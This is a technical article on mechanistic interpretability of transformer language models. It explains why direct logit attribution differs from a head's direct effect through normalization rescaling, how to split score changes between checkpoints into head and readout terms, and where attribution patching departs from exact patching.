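Direct logit attribution (DLA) keeps the normalization scale $\sigma(r)$ fixed, while computing a head's direct effect requires recomputing the scale without that head. DLA therefore only approximates the direct effect. The error depends on the rest of the model, so it can change between checkpoints even if the head doesn't.

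### How removing one head rescales the others

In the two-head model from the previous section, head A writes $(3,0)$, head B writes $(0,4)$, and the logit of "Mary" is the first coordinate of the normalized stream. Head B writes nothing to that coordinate, so its DLA on the logit is zero. But removing head B changes the stream from $(3,4)$ to $(3,0)$, which reduces its length from 5 to 3 and raises the logit from 0.6 to 1.0. Head B's direct effect is therefore $-0.4$, entirely because it lengthens the stream.

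In general, let $\ell$ be the logit or logit difference (leaving out any constant from LayerNorm's bias), $\sigma$ the normalization scale with the head and $\sigma'$ the scale without it. Then

$$\mathrm{DE}_h=\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\mathrm{DLA}_h-\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}-1\Big)\ell .$$

DLA omits the term with $\ell$. For head B, $\sigma/\sigma'$ is $5/3$, which gives $0-\tfrac23\times0.6=-0.4$. Rushing and Nanda derive the equivalent formula for replacing a head's output instead of deleting it.

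The error shrinks with a head's output, but so does the DLA, so the error stays about as large relative to the DLA even for a head that writes very little. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, a head's DLA on it is 0.5, and removing the head makes $\sigma/\sigma'$ equal to 1.02. The direct effect is then $0.51-0.30=0.21$, less than half the DLA, although the stream's size changed by only 2%.

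Rushing and Nanda measured the change in scale for a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, an open model with many saved pretraining checkpoints. Each attention layer in this model runs in parallel with its MLP layer, so only the final normalization layer comes after the head. On the 2% of tokens where the head had the highest DLA, replacing its output with output from unrelated text shrank the stream 90.66% of the time. Using the head's average output shrank it on 98.75% of these tokens, and using zeros shrank it on all of them. They think this is probably because components often write in similar directions, especially when they support the same answer, so removing one usually shortens the total.

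Across several models, they estimate that this rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat the figure as a rough guide, partly because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average. They suggest avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalization scale fixed during an ablation. Holding the scale fixed removes the discrepancy with DLA at the last step, but the experiment then no longer measures how the model itself would respond.

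### The same DLA with a much smaller direct effect

If the component that writes 12 in a third coordinate, where both unembedding rows are zero, is added back and writes 12 on every prompt, the stream's length again rises from 5 to 13. This time, multiplying the unembedding by $13/5$ compensates for the added length, so the logit of "Mary" is still $\tfrac{13}{5}\times\tfrac{3}{13}=0.6$, and the two heads' DLA scores on it are still 0.6 and 0. But removing head B now shortens the stream only from 13 to 12.37, which raises the logit to only 0.63, so head B's direct effect changes from $-0.4$ to $-0.03$.

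The two models match on this input but not on all inputs. If the heads write $(6,0)$ and $(0,8)$ on another prompt, the original model again gives "Mary" a logit of 0.6, while the enlarged one gives 1.0. The change therefore doesn't preserve the model's function, unlike the rewrites in the previous section. But it does show that exact measurements aren't automatically comparable between models, since one head's direct effect differs by a factor of 13 even though both heads write the same vectors in both models.

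### Removing the normalization layers from GPT-2

If the normalization layer always divided by the same number, $\sigma/\sigma'$ would be 1 and DLA would equal the direct effect. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025), Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues built models like this by replacing each normalization layer's variable scale with a fixed number, the average scale at that point in the model. They kept the rest of the layer (subtracting the mean, multiplying by the gains and adding the bias) because it is linear.

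Making this change everywhere at once breaks the model, so Baroni and colleagues made it in stages while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a public collection of web text. In GPT-2 small, they started at training step 20 with the normalization before the MLP layers, then moved to the normalization before the queries and keys, and then before the values. They fixed the final layer's scale at step 104 and continued training to step 300, or about 157 million tokens in all. They also penalized differences in the stream's size between token positions, because large differences made training unstable.

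The control was another copy of the original model, fine-tuned for the same number of steps with the same learning rate schedule, but with its normalization layers kept and without the penalty. The original model and this control are checkpoints from before and after ordinary fine-tuning, so the experiment is also relevant to checkpoint comparisons.

Baroni and colleagues then computed the DLA and the direct effect of every head in all three versions of GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from a filtered version of the Pile, a large text collection, and scored each head on the logit of the correct next token. Their error measure is

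$$\text{error}=\frac{\sum_i|\mathrm{DLA}_i-\mathrm{DE}_i|}{\sum_i|\mathrm{DE}_i|}\times100\%.$$

| Version of GPT-2 small | DLA error | 95% confidence interval | Loss on the filtered Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.07% | 29.92% to 66.10% | 2.790 |
| Fine-tuned control | 57.85% | 38.52% to 74.52% | 2.811 |
| No normalization layers | 0.00% | 0.00% to 0.00% | 2.876 |

The zero was guaranteed, so it mainly confirms that the code is correct. The error in the original model is more informative because researchers routinely study that model with DLA, and the scores differed from the direct effect by about half its size on average.

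The error was 8.78 percentage points higher in the control than in the original. The two confidence intervals mostly overlap, so this difference is only suggestive. Comparing the two models sequence by sequence would be a more sensitive test, since some text probably produces large errors in both.

The percentages also depend on the quantity measured. For the logit of "Mary", the error in the two-head model is 40%, and adding the component of length 12 lowers it to 5%. Adding the vector $(0,1)$ to every unembedding row of the original two-head model raises the error from 40% to 75% without changing the model's predictions. Centering the unembedding would prevent this increase, but the error for a logit difference could still differ considerably. The direct effect here is also defined by deleting a head's output completely, the kind of ablation that changed the stream's size most often in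 Rushing and Nanda's test. Replacing the output with its average would probably give a smaller error.

Studying the copy without normalization layers instead of the original could avoid the problem, but Baroni and colleagues recommend caution because the copy is a different model with similar internals. Its loss on the filtered Pile is 0.086 higher than the original's. The copy of GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, also fails badly on three of 10,000 unfiltered samples, with losses in the millions on some tokens. Those three samples contain characters or combinations that were missing from the fine-tuning data. A head's exact score in the copy is therefore not evidence of its exact score in the original.

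Only the final normalization layer affects the gap between direct logit attribution (DLA) and the direct effect. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes a way to gradually remove the internal normalization layers together, but the method keeps the final one by default to keep the residual stream's scale stable. DLA would still be approximate in such a model, even with most of the normalization gone. The paper also describes a training penalty that makes it possible to remove the final normalization layer.

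Baroni and colleagues originally concluded that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modeling. The ICLR 2026 version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, makes the narrower claim that the layers aren't essential for comparable performance after training. In the slides for that version, Baroni and colleagues list as open questions whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and why the resulting models are overconfident.

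### What else changed in those models

Removing the normalization layers had several other effects, some of which also occurred with ordinary fine-tuning. For example, removal changed the norm (length) of the residual stream at the first token. In GPT-2 medium, one attention head in layer 3 raises this norm from about 500 to 3,600, and it stays close to ten times the norm at other positions. In the copy without normalization layers, the first token's norm stays between about 300 and 500. The training penalty encourages this, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change in runs without the penalty.

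The first token often serves as an "attention sink", a position that heads attend to when there is nothing useful to copy. The share of heads giving it at least 30% of their attention fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. The norm changed much more than this, so the size of the residual stream can't be the only reason this token is a sink.

Baroni and colleagues also tested the entropy neurons described earlier, which they call "confidence neurons". They replaced the activations of the top three in GPT-2 medium with each neuron's average. In the original model, this lowered the entropy of the output (a measure of how spread out the probabilities are) by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. The effect was smaller in the fine-tuned control and absent in the copy without normalization layers, where a larger residual stream norm no longer shrinks the logits.

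The control matters most for comparing checkpoints. A few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning, on text much like GPT-2's original training data, weakened neurons that act through the normalization scale. In GPT-2 small, where the control neurons also weakened, this might help explain the possible rise in DLA error. If these neurons add less to the norm of the residual stream, each head accounts for a larger share of it, and removing a head changes the scale more. Baroni and colleagues didn't test this explanation. They suspect the fine-tuning settings caused the weakening, and they found that the set of directions the unembedding maps to nearly zero had become slightly smaller.

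Output entropy also changed. In GPT-2 medium, it was 2.86 in the original and 2.53 in the copy without normalization layers. In GPT-2 XL, it was 2.396 in the original, 2.381 in the copy without normalization layers and 2.358 in the control, so ordinary fine-tuning sharpened the predictions more than removing the layers did. Checking only the loss would have missed this sharpening, because the GPT-2 XL original and control had nearly the same loss (2.542 and 2.540). Sharper predictions often mean that the logits are further apart, which can raise many heads' DLA together.

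### How the size of the residual stream changes in training

As the algebra showed, scaling the whole residual stream uniformly doesn't affect DLA. A head's score changes when $\sigma(r)$ and the head's output change by different factors, so evidence about uneven scaling matters most.

In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) tracked the residual stream's coordinates during the pretraining of a 51-million-parameter model and several Pythia models. They measured them at the attention sink, where a few coordinates grow far larger than the rest. In the small model, the median size of a coordinate rises early in training and later falls. To find out why, they continued training from a checkpoint near the peak. The median kept rising without weight decay, but with weight decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% under the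 usual decreasing one. This is good evidence that weight decay drives the fall.

The changes were also very uneven across coordinates. Between steps 16,000 and 143,000 of Pythia-410M's training, the three largest coordinates' share of the sink token's squared norm rose from 55% to 99%. The size of the weights did not predict the activations either. In the small model, the weights that write to the largest coordinate grew from 10.8 to 11.5, while the activation per unit of weight fell from 4.2 to 3.2. A researcher therefore needs to measure $\sigma(r)$ directly.

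A similar rise and fall appears in *Algebraic Dead Directions in LayerNorm Transformers* (2026), which covers eight checkpoints of Pythia-1B. It measures how far the activations spread in the direction where they spread least, relative to the embeddings. After the last block, this ratio rose from about 12 at the start of training to 299 at step 50,000, then fell to 206 by the end. The ratio doesn't measure the length of the residual stream, which could change differently over training.

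DLA uses $\sigma(r)$ at the position where the model predicts the answer, so it matters which token these measurements come from. The sink token can behave quite differently. For instance, *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports an 11-fold norm at the first position in layer 7 of Gemma-3-12B. Averaging norms over a whole text could therefore mostly reflect a token that has no part in the score.

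Evidence on post-training, the stages that turn a pretrained base model into an assistant, is less direct. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version on 40 prompts. Norms were slightly more uniform in the base model, with a relative spread of 2.30 on the paper's index, against 2.87 in the instruction-tuned version. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) measured norms on text the models generated themselves, where the Llama base model had less stable norms than most of the instruction-tuned models. The direction of the difference may depend on whether one measures norms on prompts or on generated text.

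Variation in the normalization scale $\sigma(r)$ across prompts can change the average DLA even if the average scale stays the same. Suppose a head's output has a projection of 10 on each of two prompts. If $\sigma(r)$ is 10 on both, the DLA is 1 each time. If $\sigma(r)$ is 5 on one and 15 on the other, the DLAs are 2 and 0.67, and their average is a third higher.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares the residual stream at successive stages of post-training, on passages where a model carries digits in arithmetic. The activations changed much more between supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and preference training (training to favor better answers) than between preference training and the final model. But this measure compares whole vectors, so it would register a change in direction even if the length stayed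 the same. It therefore can't show how much $\sigma(r)$ changed.

The gains may be less of a concern. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that each normalization layer's gains have a cosine similarity of 1 between base and post-trained models, so post-training at most multiplies that layer's gains by a common factor. If this holds for the final normalization layer, changes in its gains would scale every head's DLA equally and preserve the ratios between heads. If the reported similarity is rounded, individual gains could still have changed slightly.

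None of these measurements can replace recording $\sigma(r)$ at the answer position, on the same prompts, in both checkpoints. Recording it adds almost no computation, since the model already calculates it on every forward pass. The direct effect also takes little computation, requiring only a subtraction and a new normalization for each head, without rerunning the model.

### Heads with almost no DLA that still matter

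A head can affect a model's output without any direct effect on the logits, because later layers use what it writes. Agarwal, J. and Rajbhar (2026) found an example in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, while studying why language models write a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. They replayed each model's own solution up to the wrong sign and measured that sign's lead, which is its logit minus the logit of the other sign.

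In Gemma-3-27B, the late attention heads had a DLA of about zero on this lead. On 73 held-out integration problems, zeroing one of these heads lowered the lead by 0.45, and zeroing another raised it by 0.51. Zeroing all the heads that the researchers had identified as pushing toward the wrong sign lowered the lead by 0.80 and reversed the sign in five cases. Zeroing control heads changed the lead by 0.02 and reversed no signs.

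Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to later MLP layers that read the heads' output. The five reversals favor that explanation over rescaling by the final normalization layer, which was the only way head B acted in the two-head model, where it also had no DLA. Rescaling multiplies the lead by a positive number, so it can shrink or enlarge the lead but never reverse it. The reversals would not favor the MLP explanation if the heads' DLA, which is near zero on average, was larger in exactly those cases.

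Gemma 3 normalizes an attention layer's combined output before adding it to the residual stream, so removing one head also rescales the outputs of the other heads in its layer. A per-head DLA for this model needs to include that extra scale factor, which can also differ between checkpoints.

The same study found the opposite in Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. One head had a DLA of 2.89 on matrix problems and 3.99 on integration problems, higher than any MLP layer's. But zeroing the head lowered the lead by only 0.46 and 0.23, and both effects disappeared when the researchers repeated the test.

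Normalization alone probably did not hide this head's contribution. Phi-4's average lead on the held-out matrix errors was 19.5. With that lead, by the formula, removing the head would have to shorten the stream by about 15% to cancel a DLA of 2.89. That is a lot for one head in such a large model, so later components probably did most of the compensating.

Mismatches like these can affect a whole ranking. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* ranks heads using a variant of DLA. Only two of its top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B, were also in the top ten by activation patching. Yet the ranking still identified a group of heads that Qwen3-8B needed. Disabling its top 50 heads together reduced the model's score on a test of finding information in long texts from 0.401 to zero, while disabling random heads made little difference.

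*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) uses a similar projection to rank heads, but doesn't assume that the scores add up to the effect of an intervention. It tests the selected heads by zeroing them and by patching them, since either test can miss heads that the other finds. Comparing two checkpoints this way would mean running both tests on each, with the same heads and prompts.

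## Separating a changed head from a changed unembedding

A head's DLA depends on what the head writes and on how the rest of the model reads it, so the score moves when either one changes. To separate the two, we can collect everything in the DLA formula except the head's output into one vector, the effective readout $\rho$:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_h=\rho\cdot C_h,\qquad \rho=\frac{g\odot w}{\sigma(r)}.$$

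LayerNorm also requires subtracting the mean of $\rho$'s coordinates from each coordinate. Because $\rho$ contains the normalization scale, it differs between prompts as well as between checkpoints.

### The three terms

Let the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later checkpoint. Multiplying out gives

$$\Delta\mathrm{DLA}=\underbrace{(C_1-C_0)\cdot\rho_0}_{\text{head}}+\underbrace{C_0\cdot(\rho_1-\rho_0)}_{\text{readout}}+\underbrace{(C_1-C_0)\cdot(\rho_1-\rho_0)}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

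The head term is how much the score would change if only the head's output changed, and the readout term is how much it would change if only the readout changed. The interaction term can be nonzero only when both change. One computes all three terms on each prompt, then averages each across prompts.

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same split for a whole logit. It counts the normalization as part of the hidden state (the final residual stream), which makes sense for the complete stream. For a single head, the normalization belongs in the readout, because $\sigma(r)$ depends on what every component wrote. Otherwise a head would get credit whenever other components wrote less.

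This example reuses the two-head model, with head A writing $(3,0)$ and head B writing $(0,4)$ in both checkpoints. Training changes only the unembedding row for "Mary", from $(1,0)$ to $(1,0.5)$. This changes the readout direction from $(1,-1)$ to $(1,-0.5)$, and dividing by the stream's length of 5 gives $\rho_0=(0.2,-0.2)$ and $\rho_1=(0.2,-0.1)$.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| DLA before | 0.6 | −0.8 |
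| Head term | 0 | 0 |
| Readout term | 0 | 0.4 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 |
| DLA after | 0.6 | −0.4 |

The logit difference goes from $-0.2$ to $0.2$, so the model now prefers "Mary". Head B writes exactly the same vector as before, but it appears to oppose "Mary" half as strongly. Activation patching doesn't show that the head is unchanged, since head B's patching score also halves, from 1.6 to 0.8.

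### The two-by-two design

The three terms come from four numbers, one for each combination of output and readout:

| | Old readout | New readout |
|---|---|---|
| Old output | $S_{00}=C_0\cdot\rho_0$ (old DLA) | $S_{01}=C_0\cdot\rho_1$ |
| New output | $S_{10}=C_1\cdot\rho_0$ | $S_{11}=C_1\cdot\rho_1$ (new DLA) |

The head term is $S_{10}-S_{00}$, the readout term is $S_{01}-S_{00}$, and the interaction is $S_{11}-S_{10}-S_{01}+S_{00}$. You can compute all three without running a hybrid model by saving the head's output and $\sigma(r)$ from each checkpoint on the same prompts and doing the arithmetic afterwards.

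The split between head and readout depends on the starting point. Under the new readout, the head's effect is $S_{11}-S_{01}$, which differs from the head term by the interaction. Averaging the two versions of the split divides the interaction equally between head and readout, but hides the interaction's size, which is worth knowing.

The gain and the unembedding have to be swapped together. In the earlier rewrite that moved scale between them, the gains became $(0.5,2)$ and the rows $(2,0)$ and $(0,0.5)$, with no effect on the model. Applying only the new rows to the old normalized stream, $(0.6,0.8)$, changes the logit difference from $-0.2$ to $0.8$. He and colleagues swap only the unembedding and acknowledge that their swaps are sensitive to this. Training does seem to move scale between the two: in small models they trained, a faster-learning unembedding ended up with longer rows (a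 mean length of 1.85 against 0.93 for the slowest) and a smaller final gain.

### When only the matched pairs make sense

Suppose training turns the whole residual stream by 90 degrees, and everything that reads from it turns too. Head A now writes $(0,3)$, head B writes $(-4,0)$, and the effective readout is $(0.2,0.2)$. The model behaves exactly as before and both DLA scores are unchanged, but the split gives:

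| | Head term | Readout term | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | −1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Head B | 0 | 1.6 | −1.6 | 0 |

The split attributes the change to the head in one case and to the readout in the other, although only the coordinates changed. Large terms that cancel suggest that the head and the readout changed together. In that case the crossed cells are meaningless, because they apply one checkpoint's readout to a vector in the other checkpoint's coordinates.

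A change in scale can cause the same problem. If every component writes twice as much, $\sigma(r)$ doubles and DLA doesn't change, but the new output read through the old readout scores twice as high. One could divide each head's output by its own checkpoint's $\sigma(r)$ before crossing, but the head's score would then also reflect changes in other components. I'd rather report the scale as a separate factor.

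A shared readout is fair when the two checkpoints use the same coordinates and the readout has barely changed, because the interaction is then small and the choice of readout hardly matters. How often these conditions hold has to be measured, and it differs quite a lot between pretraining and fine-tuning.

### Drift during pretraining

He and colleagues took hidden states from one checkpoint of a Pythia model and read them through the unembeddings of others. This measures the readout term for the whole stream. At step 1,000 of 143,000, Pythia-1B ranks "is" above "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", but reading the same hidden state through the final unembedding ranks "are" higher. On 320 such prompts, using the final unembedding raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925.

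That looks as if the model already encoded the answer but had not yet learned to output it. But when He and colleagues first rotated the final unembedding to match the step-1,000 one as closely as possible, accuracy fell to 0.566, not far above chance. The crossed cell therefore supports nearly opposite conclusions depending on whether one aligns the coordinates first.

The results for ordinary text are more robust. Reading states through the step-1,000 unembedding lowered next-token loss by 1.50 nats (the natural-log unit of loss) at step 256 and by 0.15 at step 512. An unembedding later than the model's own remained best under every alignment tested. Most of this text was not English, though, and the loss on English text fell by only about 0.05 nats at step 256, even with its best unembedding. From step 2,000 on, states generally did best with their own unembedding or a nearby one.

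In three Pythia models, the unembedding reorganized most between about steps 512 and 1,600. He et al. also trained 31-million-parameter models that differed only in the unembedding's learning rate. Quadrupling that rate lowered the loss at step 128 by 1.20 nats, but the final losses of all the runs were within 0.06 of each other. The hidden states changed too, so the effect didn't come only from the readout. Still, a difference in the unembedding's learning rate could easily give two early checkpoints from different training recipes different head scores.

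Unembeddings from later checkpoints aren't automatically safe as shared readouts either. Pythia-1B states from step 47,000 had a loss of 2.50 with the unembedding from step 102,000, 5.55 with the one from step 116,000 and 2.95 with the one from step 130,000. Using the step-116,000 unembedding as the shared readout could badly distort the scores.

Trying more readouts also has limits, because a head might write useful information and still have almost no DLA under any available readout. At step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a linear probe (a simple classifier trained on the hidden states) could tell singular from plural subjects 93% of the time, while the model's own unembedding and the best of the other intermediate unembeddings were both at chance.

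### Drift during fine-tuning

LoRA trains small add-on matrices and keeps the original weights fixed, so it leaves the unembedding unchanged unless it adds an adapter there. In the reinforcement learning runs in *What Broke & Why* (2026), the LoRA adapters skipped the unembedding, and the embedding, unembedding and normalization weights stayed identical to the base model's, whereas full fine-tuning changed them. When the unembedding and normalization weights are unchanged in this way, only $\sigma(r)$ can change the readout, and the readout term reduces to $\mathrm{DLA}_0\,(\sigma_0/\sigma_1-1)$.

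Papers disagree on how many weights full fine-tuning changes. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98% of parameters changed in every post-trained variant of Qwen3-14B, including the one trained by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning typically left 70% or more of parameters unchanged, counting changes below 0.00001 as no change. That threshold probably explains much of the disagreement. In *What Broke & Why*, no weight moved by as much as 1% of the base weights' standard deviation. For a head score, how far the readout direction turned matters more than how many weights changed.

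*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) directly measures how much fine-tuning changes the readout of a reward model, which has a single vector instead of an unembedding matrix because it outputs one score per text. The vector was trainable, but the cosine similarity between its values before and after fine-tuning was about 0.99, a rotation of about 8 degrees. It is therefore reasonable to use the base readout for both checkpoints when comparing large effects.

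The evidence for vocabulary matrices is less direct. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) broke the unembeddings of two base models and their instruction-tuned versions into their strongest directions. The directions were almost the same in both versions of Gemma-2-2B, but several changed a lot in Qwen2.5-1.5B, where some that had favored brackets now favored words in several languages. However, Qwen's directions after the first have similar strengths, so a small change in the matrix can mix them thoroughly, and individual rows may not have moved far. *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models* also finds that output matrices mostly keep their structure, with some exceptions.

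Even a very high similarity between a token's old and new unembedding rows can mislead, because the logit difference depends on the difference between two tokens' rows. Suppose the rows for "Mary" and "John" are $(10,1)$ and $(10,-1)$, and the "Mary" row becomes $(10,0)$. The old and new "Mary" rows have a cosine similarity of 0.995, yet the readout direction shrinks from $(0,2)$ to $(0,1)$, which halves every head's DLA. Real unembeddings also have a large component common to all rows, as He and colleagues found, so the researcher should measure drift in the readout direction for the actual answer tokens.

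The coordinates seem to change little during ordinary post-training. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, compared the layers of eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found average cosine similarities of about 0.99 or higher. A large rotation of the residual stream would have lowered them. Four Qwen2.5 models given continued pretraining on code or mathematics, however, had similarities of only 0.53 to 0.75 with their base. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compared activations instead and reports similarities above 0.96 throughout fine-tuning. But a single head contributes little to the residual stream, so its output could change considerably without lowering that figure much.

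Swapping components between models gives more convincing evidence of compatibility than measuring their similarity. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) did an early swap in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. A tuned lens is a set of learned maps, one per layer, that translate intermediate hidden states into a form the unembedding can decode. They copied the maps from LLaMA-13B to Vicuna-13B, its fine-tuned chat version, and lost at most 0.3 bits per byte compared with maps trained on Vicuna. This supports the view that the two models' hidden states share coordinates, but it is little evidence that the models could share an unembedding, because the test used Vicuna's own.

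*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) traced where fine-tuned models hold newly learned facts. It found the same pattern with the pretrained and fine-tuned unembeddings, though accuracy at the first entity in a sentence was somewhat higher with the fine-tuned one. Wang combined all 28 layers of base Qwen2.5-7B with the instruction-tuned version's embedding, final normalization and unembedding. The hybrid scored 74.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, against 72.9% for the intact instruction-tuned model. In Llama-3.2-1B, however, blending the last layer toward its base version raised the loss by as much as 2.76 nats. One explanation is that this layer and the unembedding had changed together, but Wang didn't test it.

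If a model ties its embedding to its unembedding, changes in how it reads a token also change how it scores that token as an answer. *Bus-Conditioned Zero-Shot Trajectory Generation via Task Arithmetic* (2026) notes that the training library Unsloth automatically separates the two matrices when a user adds tokens and then trains adapters. A researcher who then uses the input matrix as the readout would have the wrong weights. The base model also has no row for added chat tokens, so if one of them is the answer token, the whole old-readout column is empty and the change in score can't be split between the head and the unembedding.

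### Circuit-Diff and its null floor

Friedman and Song (2026) faced a version of the same problem in *Circuit-Diff*. They edited the MLP weights of Gemma-2-2B to change single facts, for example moving the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome, and looked for internal features that changed. To find these features, they used a cross-layer transcoder rather than the unembedding. The transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates the MLP layers using 426,000 features, only a small share of which are active on any prompt.

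They took a transcoder that Piotrowski and Hanna had already released for the original model and fine-tuned a copy of it on the edited one, which gave four combinations:

| | Original transcoder | Fine-tuned transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | A | D |
| Edited model | B | C |

Comparing A with B changes the model but keeps the same transcoder, while comparing B with C changes only the transcoder. D applies a refitted transcoder to the unedited model, which shows the effect of refitting alone. After one edit, D was almost the same as A. With 50 or more edited facts, fine-tuning changed the transcoder so much that the similarity between A and D fell as low as about 0.2, and comparing B with C no longer isolated the edit.

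Holding the original transcoder fixed also lowered the score for how much of the computation it could account for. The median drop was about 0.3 on prompts about the edited fact, but the score barely changed on prompts about other facts. Fine-tuning recovered very little of the drop.

Counting every feature that appeared or disappeared was nearly useless. Across 500 edits, features that appeared made up 94.4% of the edited model's active features, and those that disappeared made up 27.2% of the original's. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much activations changed on control prompts about different subjects with the same original answer. They kept only features that moved more than the 99th percentile of those changes, a null floor that cut the two shares to 14.0% and 3.2%. The floor can't remove every false alarm, because the transcoder works worst on the edited prompts and the control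 prompts don't reveal that error.

The four-way design also works for unembeddings, with the two effective readouts in place of the two transcoders. It's simpler here, since both readouts already exist and the projection leaves no reconstruction error. The floor is harder to set, because a single edit leaves most facts unchanged but fine-tuning may affect every prompt. A better null would be a second checkpoint trained for just as long on text unrelated to the task. The floor would then be the 99th percentile of the head term's absolute size in that control. In GPT-2 small, one or two of the 144 heads would still exceed it on a typical prompt by chance, so a head should pass on many prompts before anyone calls it changed. The readout term needs its own floor, because the control training also changes the unembedding.

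## Controlled tests of gradient estimates against exact patching

A head's DLA can change because the unembedding changed. An attribution patching score can also change because it only estimates the result of activation patching, and the estimate may be more accurate in one checkpoint than in the other.

### The missing curvature term

Let $a$ be a head's output on the clean prompt, $\delta$ the corrupted output minus the clean one, and $M(a)$ the metric as a function of that output, with everything else about the prompt fixed. A Taylor expansion around $a$ gives

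$$\underbrace{M(a+\delta)-M(a)}_{\text{exact effect}}=\underbrace{\nabla M(a)^{\top}\delta}_{\text{estimate}}+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta+\Phi(\delta),$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives at $a$. Attribution patching keeps only the gradient term. For small patches, the largest part it leaves out is half the curvature along the patch. Everything of third order and above is in $\Phi$. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, show that $\Phi$ is at most $L\|\delta\|^3/6$, where $L$ limits how quickly the Hessian changes along the patch. Doubling the patch therefore makes the curvature term four times as large and this bound eight times as large.

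The exact effect depends on the metric at only two points, the clean and the corrupted output, while the estimate depends on the slope at the clean output. Training can change the slope and leave both end points where they were. Suppose the head's output is a single number $z$, equal to 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the later layers turn it into the metric

$$M(z)=z+c\,(z^2-z).$$

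For any $c$, the metric is 1 at the clean output and 0 at the corrupted one, so exact patching always gives $-1$. The slope at $z=1$ is $1+c$, so attribution patching gives $-(1+c)$:

| $c$ | Exact effect | Attribution patching | Half the curvature along the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

If training moved $c$ from 0 to 1, the head would appear twice as important, and if it moved $c$ from 0 to $-1$, the head would appear to do nothing.

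The case $c=1$, where the metric is $z^2$, resembles what can happen in attention, which multiplies queries by keys, when one earlier component feeds both. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, give an example with an input of 3, a query weight of 4 and a key weight of 5. The product is $12\times15=180$, so setting the input to zero lowers it by 180, but the gradient estimate of that drop is 360.

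Writing $\hat\Delta$ for the estimate, $\Delta$ for the exact effect and $E=\Delta-\hat\Delta$ for the error, the change in score between checkpoints 0 and 1 is

$$\hat\Delta_1-\hat\Delta_0=(\Delta_1-\Delta_0)-(E_1-E_0).$$

An error that is the same in both checkpoints cancels, even a large one. The trouble comes from errors that training changes.

Those errors can change even if training doesn't change the head. For MLP neurons in three models, Zhang and Wang compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with that of the whole computation from the neuron to the metric. The second was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r=0.04$). A correction based on the neuron's own curvature gave larger errors than no correction, at above 750%. So fine-tuning only the later layers could make the estimate for an early component more or less accurate. In GPT-2 small,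 the early layers also have the roughest path to the output, with the median estimate of $L$ falling from 0.065 for heads in the first layer to 0.0001 for heads in the last. Gemma-2-2B has no such clear trend.

### Attention, cancellation and normalization

Kramár and colleagues first described several of these errors and introduced a corrected method called AtP\*. They focused mainly on false negatives, which are important components that receive attribution patching scores near zero.

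One cause is saturated attention. Suppose a later head attends to "Mary" because of what an earlier head wrote. Let $x$ be how far the attention score of "Mary" is above that of all other positions combined, so that the attention weight on "Mary" is $1/(1+e^{-x})$. In the first checkpoint, $x=3$ and the weight is 0.953. Corrupting the earlier head lowers $x$ to 0 and the weight to 0.5, so the exact drop is 0.453. The slope at $x=3$ is 0.045, so the gradient estimate of the drop is 0.136.

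Suppose training doubles the later head's queries, so that $x$ starts at 6. The exact drop rises slightly, to 0.498, but the predicted drop falls to 0.015. A researcher using gradients would conclude that the earlier head had lost about nine tenths of its influence on this attention weight, when it had gained a little.

For a patched query or key, AtP\* recomputes the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onward. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about which country a city is in, this correction accounted for most of the improvement among attention components. But it corrects only the softmax immediately after the patched query or key, so when the patched component is a head's output, as in the example, the ordinary gradient still passes through the later head's softmax.

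Edin and colleagues describe a related problem they call attention self-repair. If a head divides its attention equally between two positions with the same content, lowering one attention score moves the weight to the other position and the output stays the same, so the gradient on each score is zero. This is the correct effect of changing one score, and exact patching of that score would give the same result. Neither method shows the effect of suppressing both scores together.

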